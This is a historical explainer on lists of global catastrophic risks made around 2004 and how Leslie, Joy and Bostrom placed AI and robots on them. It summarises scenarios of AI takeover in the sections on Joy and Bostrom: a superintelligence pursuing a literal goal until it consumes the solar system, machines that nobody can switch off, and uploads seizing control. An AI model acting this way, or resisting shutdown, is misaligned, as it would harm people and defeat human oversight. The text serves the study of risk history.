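# Lists of global catastrophic risks from around 2004, and where they placed artificial intelligence and robotics

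## What is a global catastrophic risk, and why were scholars listing such risks around 2004?

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people worldwide, whether or not humanity later recovers. Pandemics and nuclear war are familiar examples. Between 1996 and 2008, a few philosophers, scientists, jurists and journalists listed such dangers and tried to judge which deserved the most attention. Their lists included artificial intelligence (AI) and robots well before either could do much.

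### Two definitions

The death toll in the definition comes from *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an article the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) wrote for the World Economic Forum's yearly magazine. It describes events that cause "tens or hundreds of millions of deaths" but fall far short of ending the human race. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) set a slightly lower threshold. It excludes an earthquake that kills 10,000 people and includes a disaster that kills 10 million or does $10 trillion of damage, even if some region escapes unhurt, but it deliberately leaves the cutoff between those points vague. The Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward all qualify, so global catastrophes have happened many times.

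Existential risk is a much narrower category. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, the size of the one scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs, would be an existential danger to humans. The 1918 influenza was not one, because humanity recovered. Bostrom also did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, though it would be terrible for the cities hit.

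The second half of his definition covers cases in which people survive but can never recover or advance, for example under a repressive world government that nobody can overthrow. Such a government might not kill millions. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, which works because they start from "serious damage to human well-being". If we count only deaths, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

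Bostrom also held that something can be a risk even if it later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom considered it a risk at the time because people have to act on the probabilities their knowledge supports. Many entries on the lists are risks in this subjective sense.

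### The dangers that recur

An engineered pandemic would start from an organism altered in a laboratory. In the worst case Bostrom described in 2006, the organism would be highly virulent, spread easily, incubate for a long time and resist medicines. The deliberate release of a dangerous organism is called bioterror, and its accidental release is called bioerror. The same pair of words, "terror" and "error", appears in the subtitle of *Our final hour* by the astronomer Martin Rees (2003).

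Nuclear war threatens people far from the explosions because soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. It was unclear whether this could cause human extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nobody could rule it out, and in 2006 that existing stockpiles were probably too small to cause it, though a future arms race might enlarge them. In nuclear terrorism, a non-state group obtains or builds a bomb. One bomb in one city would probably kill fewer than 10 million people, so the place of nuclear terrorism on the lists depends on what might follow, such as economic collapse, social breakdown or retaliation.

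Runaway warming is a rise in temperature that feeds on itself. It may have happened on Venus, where the temperature is about 450 °C. Bostrom thought it much less plausible than the mid-range forecasts of climate change. An asteroid or comet would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres across to wipe out humanity, and even one-kilometre bodies strike the Earth only about once every half a million years.

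The remaining dangers come from things that nobody has yet made. Molecular nanotechnology is the hypothetical building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves. In the "grey goo" scenario, self-copying machines escape control and consume living matter. Bostrom worried more about deliberate misuse than about such an accident, because careful engineers could leave out the self-copying or make the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made of roughly equal numbers of three kinds of quark, whereas ordinary nuclei have only two kinds. Some types of strangelet, if produced in a particle collider, might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. A superintelligence is a machine or other mind far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. The fear is that its builders mistakenly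 give it the wrong goals and nobody can stop it.

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike, but there is no record of past events to count for strangelets or superintelligence. Researchers usually ask specialists for their probabilities instead, a method called expert elicitation, but the early authors mostly relied on their own judgement.

### What "AI" and "robots" meant in 2004

Most general readers in 2004 knew thinking machines from films such as *The Matrix* (1999), Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), the third *Terminator* film (2003) and *I, Robot* (summer 2004). Newspapers used the same vocabulary. The Independent's review of Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (the book's British title) listed "super-intelligent robots" among the threats, alongside genetically modified organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines. The word "robot" suggests a body, but the argument about superintelligence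 applies to any program with harmful goals and enough ability to act on them.

Real systems were a long way from either. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner on sale since 2002, navigated largely by bumping into furniture. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross roughly 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got stuck after about seven miles. Software could filter spam and, with frequent mistakes, transcribe speech, but no program could hold an open-ended conversation or write another program on request. A reader who saw superintelligence on a list of dangers therefore had films to judge it by but no working system.

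Bostrom suggested that people find a future plausible when it resembles stories they already know, an effect he called "good-story bias". Films show human heroes fighting off robot warriors, but they seldom show humanity dying out suddenly, because that makes poor entertainment. He advised trusting dramatic scenarios less and dull ones more. For AI, this counts against a war with robots and in favour of a quick disaster.

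### Warnings about one danger at a time

Scientists had been warning of man-made catastrophe for half a century, usually about one danger each. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the history of these warnings. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1960s Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the case against pesticides; it named nuclear war as the other main problem of the age but focused on chemicals. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, modelled population, industry, pollution and resources together and forecast that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. In the early 1980s the astronomer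 Carl Sagan and his colleagues publicised nuclear winter.

Anyone who lists several dangers has to decide which are worse, a decision none of these authors had to make. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave two practical reasons for comparing dangers. Attention and money are scarce, so people who study risks one at a time may focus on one that has caught the public imagination and neglect a worse one. A precaution against one danger can also increase another, and nobody will notice this without looking at both. They added that the dangers share mechanisms. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the air with soot or dust and change the climate.

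Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer and biochemist, had already compared global catastrophes in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) call it the first non-fiction book to classify the entire range. Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, because most earlier work had addressed particular scenarios.

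### The events of 1991 to 2003

The end of the Cold War allowed people to worry more about other risks. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, keeps a "Doomsday Clock" on which midnight stands for global destruction. In 1991 its editors set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. According to The Spectator (2003), Rees accepted that the old nuclear threat had receded but expected other threats to overshadow it, because individuals and small groups would soon have technologies that were just as destructive and harder to control.

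A dispute over a particle collider then introduced the public for the first time to a danger that existed only in theory. Physicists had already discussed a similar danger in private. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a 1978 committee meeting at Berkeley about whether an accelerator there might create super-dense matter that would swallow the Earth. The committee wrote a one-page report concluding that this would not happen, but the report never circulated widely.

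In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. *Scientific American* described the machine in March, and readers wrote in to ask whether it might do something irreversible, such as make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a black hole was out of the question. He called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though not a dangerous one. In July the London *Sunday Times* ran a story headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". By then the laboratory's director had appointed a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, to look into the danger.

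Their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued first from theory. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four things held together:

- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to matter;
- a collision of heavy nuclei can produce such a lump;
- the lump carries a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel a positive one.

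The four physicists thought each of these unlikely, and noted that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei strike iron on the Moon's surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, or some 10²⁸ times in the Moon's history, without destroying it. To address a separate fear, that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state and destroy everything, they used a calculation that Rees himself had made with Piet Hut in 1983. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹, which puts the chance of disaster below roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

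The Moon argument is incomplete because a strangelet made there by a fast cosmic ray might break up against the next nucleus it met, while one made in a collider could come out almost at rest and survive. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, considered collisions in open space instead and, according to Kapusta, put the yearly chance at less than 1 in 5 million. Jaffe and colleagues replied that contrived assumptions could defeat this limit too, and that the real assurance came from basic physics. Later evidence favoured their view. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, found that data from Brookhaven had strengthened the case against strangelets.

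However, Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to say how small a probability would be acceptable, or to weigh it against the size of the loss. Such weighing is part of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, calculated as probability times loss. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, took up the matter in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), in which the collider features prominently.

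A more tangible case came from biology in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Bostrom put the death rate at 100% among unvaccinated mice and 50% among vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but its relative smallpox does, and the same change might let smallpox get past the vaccine. The team published its work, starting a dispute over whether it should have. Bostrom thought the quick publication showed how hard it would be to contain dangerous knowledge.

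The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and over the following weeks letters containing anthrax spores killed five more. Both tolls were far below 10 million, but the attacks mattered to the lists because a small group carried out the first and, as the FBI later concluded, a single scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the letters. Rees, in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, warned in 2003 that in a connected world "just one such loner could be one too many". In the spring of that year SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. It infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health authorities contained it.

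The attacks and the epidemic probably did more to draw readers to the lists than to prompt their writing. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, before all of these events except the end of the Cold War, and the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in 2000. Bostrom had a first version of his paper in 2001. Rees's book went on sale in Britain on 1 May 2003, while SARS was still spreading, so the epidemic can hardly have prompted it.

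| Year | Author | Work | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | John Leslie | *The End of the World* | Book by a philosopher |
| 2000 | Bill Joy | "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | Magazine essay |
| 2002 | Bostrom | *Existential Risks* | Journal article |
| 2003 | Rees | *Our Final Hour* (in Britain, *Our Final Century*) | Book for general readers |
| 2004 | Richard Posner | *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* | Book by a judge and legal scholar |
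| 2008 | Bostrom and Cirkovic | *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Edited collection of essays |

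## What did John Leslie and Bill Joy say about computers and robots before 2002?

Isaac Asimov had already given computers a small place in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). The book sorts disasters into five classes, from the end of the universe down to events that would destroy civilisation but leave survivors. A reader's review on LibraryThing mentions a brief treatment of "computerisation" in the last class. According to Kirkus Reviews, Asimov thought the urgent dangers were nuclear war and familiar troubles such as overpopulation, pollution and scarce resources. John Leslie and Bill Joy gave computers and robots much more weight, for partly different reasons.

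### Leslie's catalogue

Leslie (1996) listed the dangers he saw in *The end is nigh*, an article in *Times Higher Education* published a month before his book. He started with nuclear war, because the bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed and were spreading to poor nations. He then turned to biological warfare, where gene splicing could produce essentially new diseases and an aggressor's own vaccine might fail. Next he listed pollution, the loss of the ozone layer, and runaway warming driven by methane from the land and seabed. He feared that these might combine with habitat destruction to cause a general environmental collapse, and that crowded cities would breed new diseases.

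He turned only after these to "more exotic dangers": exploding stars, asteroids, particle accelerators, an engineered organism that chokes out all other life, grey goo and computers. His discussion of accelerators anticipated the Brookhaven dispute by three years, including the doubt about whether cosmic rays prove such machines safe. He ended with bad philosophy, meaning theories that see no tragedy in human extinction.

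The book has a longer catalogue, which the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced in his review, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996).

| Group | Dangers, in Leslie's order |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological warfare; chemical warfare; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised: natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
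| Often unrecognised: man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of another technology that had become crucial to survival; a new big bang made in a laboratory; a change in the state of empty space; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Some religious beliefs; pessimism about the value of life; the view that only reducing suffering matters; the prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off |

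Leslie listed computers eighteenth, but he grouped the dangers by familiarity and cause and did not rank them. Asteroids, for example, come ninth, behind chemical warfare, which is much less likely to kill everyone. The grouping is more informative than the position, because it shows that in 1996 Leslie counted computers among the dangers that people often failed to notice.

### Three worries about computers

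Leslie's article gives three reasons to fear computers. They controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret. They ran important information systems that might break down catastrophically. And people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the twenty-first century. Several thought it might be good if computers then replaced all humans, since the machines could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. Leslie reported that at least one expert was already working towards this.

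The worries about weapons and information systems require only faulty machines, not intelligent ones. Leslie's favourite example was probably the millennium bug, the fear that older computers would misread the year 2000. Quentin Smith (1998) records in a note in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* that Leslie mentioned it when answering a reviewer's criticism. Leslie cited press forecasts that 45,000 mainframe computers might crash and that prevention might cost $600 billion, along with a US Defense Department warning that some weapon systems could run out of control. After extensive repairs, the date passed with only minor failures.

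Replacement by machines is the only one of the three that resembles the later fear of superintelligence. But Bostrom feared a mistake by the machine's builders, whereas Leslie thought people might hand over control deliberately. He told the journalist Andrew Smith (2001), in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, that a takeover "with our tacit or explicit blessing" was more likely than one against our wishes. He would not have minded a takeover by conscious machines, but he doubted that machines would be conscious, however clever they became. Without consciousness, a universe full of them would contain no lives worth living.

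When Leslie wrote in the article that full-sized computers posed "the main threat in the near future", he was comparing them with the miniature computers inside self-copying nanomachines, not with nuclear war. He expected grey goo to take another two or three centuries. Andrew Smith reported that Leslie considered global warming and biological warfare more immediate than either superintelligent computers or grey goo. In the summary of a later paper, *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), the only danger from computers that Leslie named was the replacement of humans.

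### The doomsday argument and Leslie's estimates

The doomsday argument, which the Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter devised in the early 1980s, is a reason to raise one's initial estimate of the risk of extinction. It relies on Bayes's rule, under which a hypothesis becomes more probable if it made the evidence more likely. Leslie explained it with lotteries, and the reviewer John Reilly gives an example in Espen's *The Long View*. Suppose you think it 98% likely that a lottery has 1,000 tickets and 2% likely that it has only 10. Your ticket then comes up in the first three draws. The chance of that was 3 in 10 with ten tickets and 3 in 1,000 with a thousand. Multiplying each chance by its starting probability gives 0.006 for the small lottery and 0.00294 for the large one, so the small lottery is now about 67% likely. Leslie treated a person's place in history as the ticket, and argued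 that living now is evidence for a short human history. About a tenth of all the humans ever born were alive in 1996, so their position would be fairly ordinary if humanity died out soon. If humanity went on to fill the galaxy, perhaps only one person in 10,000 would have lived when they did.

Before he applied this argument, Leslie put the risk of extinction within 500 years at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate", and afterwards he put it at 40%. The full calculation would have given about 98% with his figures, because it multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand. He stopped far short of that because the universe may be partly indeterministic. If the future is still open, there may not yet be any fact about how many humans will ever live, which weakens the comparison with a lottery whose tickets have already been printed.

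Most later authors cite the 30% risk of extinction within five centuries from Leslie's book, which put the chance of avoiding it at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Leslie told Quentin Smith that his estimate was 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it. The 30% and the 40% are therefore two versions of the same judgement, and the ten-point gap between texts from the same spring shows how rough it was. Joy later quoted the 30% as if the doomsday argument would raise it further, which contradicts Leslie's explanation. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) correctly described the figure as partly based on the argument.

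Most of Leslie's famous figure comes from an abstract argument, and only about 5 points come from the dangers themselves. In a mailing-list message about the book, Bostrom (1998) called the argument probably the most important thing to happen in philosophy for a long time, but many philosophers reject it. One common objection is that an ancient Roman could have used the same reasoning and would have been wrong. Leslie answered that the Roman did live at an unlikely time, and that the population explosion has since changed the odds. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen finds a "crucial flaw" in the argument. Leslie later accepted, in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, that applying it was controversial.

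Neither figure shows how much Leslie worried about computers. He declined to combine separate probabilities for each danger, arguing that the total risk could not exceed 100%. Bracewell objected that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death. Bracewell was right about the mathematics, but actuaries have records of past deaths, and Leslie had no such records for most of his dangers.

### Joy's essay

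Bill Joy wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, where he was chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

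Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would become too complicated for humans to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans kept control, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need anybody else's work. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

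Joy found an economic version of the same fear in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans with the South American marsupials that died out after competitors arrived from the north. In a completely free market, robot companies would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output, but Moravec expected robots to eventually succeed humans.

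Joy centred his case on self-replication, although neither argument requires a robot to copy itself. It let him treat genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one class, which he called GNR, because one engineered germ, nanomachine or robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, also require rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities. The new technologies might need only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them to cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing them for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

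Joy did not rank the dangers from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In genetics he feared an engineered plague, and in nanotechnology he feared grey goo, with the enabling breakthrough quite likely within 20 years. He gave 2030 as his date for intelligent robots. He had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Such circuits might let computing power keep doubling every 18 months for another 30 years, roughly a millionfold increase. Joy thought this was enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. He worried less about nuclear war causing extinction, because he thought that reducing the world's arsenals to 100 weapons would remove that threat.

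The weak point in Joy's timetable is the step from computing power to intelligence. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that computers clearly could not think. For the rest of the timetable, he relied on Moravec and Kurzweil, who both welcomed the outcome he feared.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. He considered defensive shields but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system against nanomachines, for instance, might attack living things. As a precedent, he cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international treaties of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical ones. Joy admitted that inspection would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets, and would require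 companies to give up some secrecy and people some privacy. The commercial difference seriously weakens the precedent, because a government that gives up biological weapons loses no profitable industry.

### The replies

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, criticized both Joy's forecast and his remedy. In extracts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argues that faster chips do not necessarily make smarter machines. He also doubts that anyone could choose in advance which technologies to give up, since people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society.

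In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties then greatly slowed the technology. Consumers, they said, were already doing the same to genetically modified food. They called worries about robots premature, because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child. That judgement is now out of date, since programs can learn from data and hold conversations, but the point about social resistance does not depend on what machines can do.

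Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also questioned the danger of self-replication. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and that artificial replicators worked only under carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions. This is a good answer to grey goo but a weaker one for software. Their ultimate defence there was to disconnect or shut down the computer, but Kaczynski's passage had described a society that could no longer safely do so.

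They also reported an early poll of specialists at a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000. The specialists rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. That is a very confident answer to a question with no time limit, and Moravec, one of the best-known people in the field, disagreed with it.

Other critics shared Joy's high expectations of the technology but rejected his proposal to relinquish it. Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), thought its development was inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called the proposal unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored earlier thinking about these technologies. Moravec, who later wrote about robots for a newspaper's survey of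 dangers, told Andrew Smith that Joy had accepted the possibility of such machines and then "panicked". He regarded robots as humanity's descendants and thought people should bow out gracefully.

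## Where did Nick Bostrom's 2002 ranking put superintelligence?

Nick Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth of eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out. It came after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, and just ahead of engineered diseases. Bostrom knew the earlier lists well, recommending Leslie's book for further detail and thanking Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions. He tried to rank the dangers by probability, which neither of them had done.

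The paper grew out of a talk in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Bostrom wrote in a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, that he had given destructive uses of nanotechnology "particular attention". The abstract he posted in May 2001 named nanotechnology and machine intelligence but not nuclear war, which he added for the journal. The occasion helps explain why nanotechnology takes up so much of the paper, though it does not prove that the audience influenced the ranking.

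### Scope, intensity and the four classes

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid with six cells.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

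"Terminal" covers irreversible crippling as well as death, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. Bostrom counted a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

The grid therefore determines much of how risks compare before they are ranked. A machine that nobody could ever overrule might fall in a higher category than a far deadlier pandemic. Bostrom thought terminal global risks needed separate treatment because people cannot learn by trial and error when a disaster leaves no survivors. Protection against these risks also benefits people who do not pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little of it.

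He then divided existential risks into four classes, whose names he based partly on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The classes depend on the idea of "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class | What happens | Dangers, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | The eleven in the next table |
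| Crunches | Humans survive but never reach posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static society that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a fall in inherited intelligence; technology that proves too difficult; something unforeseen |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by a human mind running on a computer; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime; something unforeseen |
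| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Erosion of values by evolution; destruction by extraterrestrials; something unforeseen |

Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang. He said the shrieks had "substantial probability" but did not compare them with the bangs.

### The eleven bangs

Bostrom ranked the risks in each class separately. When later writers refer to his ranking, they usually mean the list of bangs. The last column of the table below describes the main support for each entry in 2002.

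| Place | Danger | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Theoretical designs; nobody had built such a machine |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Real arsenals; uncertain knowledge of the effects on climate |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation we are living in | A philosophical argument |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | An argument and a thought experiment |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | The mousepox experiment and progress in genetics |
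| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | Theoretical designs |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | None, since it is a catch-all |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Speculation; theory and cosmic rays count against it |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A long record of epidemics, none of which ended the species |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A geological record of impacts |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | A possible precedent on Venus |

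Bostrom ranked the risks by his rough estimate of how likely each was to cause the extinction of intelligent life on Earth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and disclaimed "any firm assertions". He gave no probability or time period for any single risk, so the ranking doesn't show how much more likely he thought the first was than the fourth. He also listed some dangers he had left out as too unlikely to cause human extinction, including supervolcanoes, exploding stars and the loss of biodiversity.

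Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first because he expected attack to be easier than defence. A machine that copies itself and eats organic matter seemed much simpler to design than a worldwide system for catching such machines, so there would probably be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Like Joy, he thought the technology would be hard to regulate. If states acquired it, each might fear that a rival would strike first.

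The word "robots" occurs in the list's first-place entry, where it refers to machines the size of bacteria that have nothing to do with AI. Humanlike robots appear in the paper only as enemies in films and in a footnote, where Bostrom considered the idea that a population of roughly human-level robots might exterminate us in a conventional war. He called that probability "extremely small", while noting that the idea was common in the mass media.

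The entry on superintelligence is a few sentences long. In Bostrom's example of a wrongly chosen goal, somebody tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The mistake is to turn a subgoal into a "supergoal". Solving the problem mattered only because it served some human purpose, but the machine pursues the solution above everything else.

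The example needs neither malice nor consciousness nor a robot body, which makes it less demanding than most film plots. But it does need several other things:

- Somebody builds a superintelligence. Bostrom wrote "when", not "if".
- The machine keeps to the literal goal. It would presumably be clever enough to know that the person who asked wanted to stay alive, so this knowledge must make no difference to what it does.
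- Intelligence brings enough physical power to rebuild planets. Bostrom stated this assumption openly. In practice it probably requires something like advanced nanotechnology, so the fourth entry depends partly on the technology in the first.
- Nobody switches the machine off in time.

The last assumption has received detailed criticism. People who worry about AI usually argue that it is hard to design a machine that is competent at its work, shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the informal and formal arguments for this claim each need substantial further assumptions and evidence. This means that a powerful machine with a bad goal is not enough for the disaster, though it does not show that shutdown would be easy. Bostrom does not discuss in his short entry how people would try to stop the machine.

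Bostrom referred readers to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to make AI safe, for a longer analysis. He cited Moravec and Kurzweil, the two forecasters Joy had relied on, among others, for the prospect of superintelligence itself.

### Superintelligence outside the bangs

AI matters more in the paper than its fourth place suggests, because Bostrom returned to it in the other classes of risk. All three specific shrieks can involve a superhuman mind running on a computer.

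The first starts with an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain to a computer. An upload could run faster than a brain and improve its own design, and each improved version would be better at making the next. If this happened quickly, the upload might become far more capable than anyone else, invent new technologies and stop others from following. The future would then reflect the wishes of a single, perhaps selfish, individual. The second, flawed superintelligence, starts with the same programming error as the fourth bang, but here the machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Under the heading of a repressive world regime, Bostrom described a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so the danger comes from the group while the machine works as intended.

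The leading whimper also involves thinking machines. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people do. Those that spent nothing on play, art or other unproductive activities would outcompete the rest, and the survivors might not be conscious. Bostrom thought a single authority over all of civilisation was one possible way to prevent this, and he mentioned a friendly superintelligence as one candidate for the role.

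The boundaries between the classes are also unclear for machines. A bang ends "Earth-originating intelligent life", so read literally, the definition might not cover a superintelligence that killed every human and carried on, since it would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth. In a footnote, Bostrom classed a machine that held humanity back forever as a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, so he evidently thought that some machines could count. He gave no figures, so nobody can add up AI's appearances to get a total, but a combined ranking of all four classes could well have placed AI above fourth.

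Bostrom's policy advice, however, treated superintelligence partly as a remedy. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He wanted superintelligence early because its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway. It could also give advice on policy and shorten the period without a defence against nanotechnology. Having nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it possible to upload human minds. By contrast, he was prepared in the extreme case to support a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused regulation of nanotechnology. So a technology's high place on his list did not by itself show whether he wanted it sped up or delayed.

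Bostrom gave AI less space when he wrote for business and political leaders. In his 2006 essay for the World Economic Forum's magazine, he discussed designer pathogens, colliders, nuclear war and nanotechnology, then asked what would happen if people built self-improving computers more intelligent than themselves. He left the question unanswered, though he later mentioned rapid evolution among machine intelligences. Robots appear in the essay as space probes that copy themselves until they have used up the resources of the cosmos. That year he also spoke about AI and existential risk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007).

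### How he reached 25%

Bostrom distinguished a direct and an indirect way to estimate the total risk. The direct way is to give each danger a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. Adding is correct only if each probability is the chance that that danger strikes first; otherwise the sum counts overlaps twice. Bostrom did not calculate a total, but he listed some of the things one would need to know, such as how much harder it is to build a defence against nanomachines than to build the machines, and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

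The indirect way uses general facts about the world instead of guesses about particular technologies. Bostrom considered four:

- **The silence of the sky.** Nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrial life, so at least one step between a habitable planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable. If that step lies in our past, for instance at the origin of the first self-copying molecules, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, most advanced civilisations may destroy themselves. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent with the luckier answer. Finding that life had arisen independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easy.
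- **Observer selection.** Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so our survival shows less resilience than it seems to. The doomsday argument belongs here as well. Bostrom now held that it might be sound in theory but that it would be a mistake to apply it to our actual situation.
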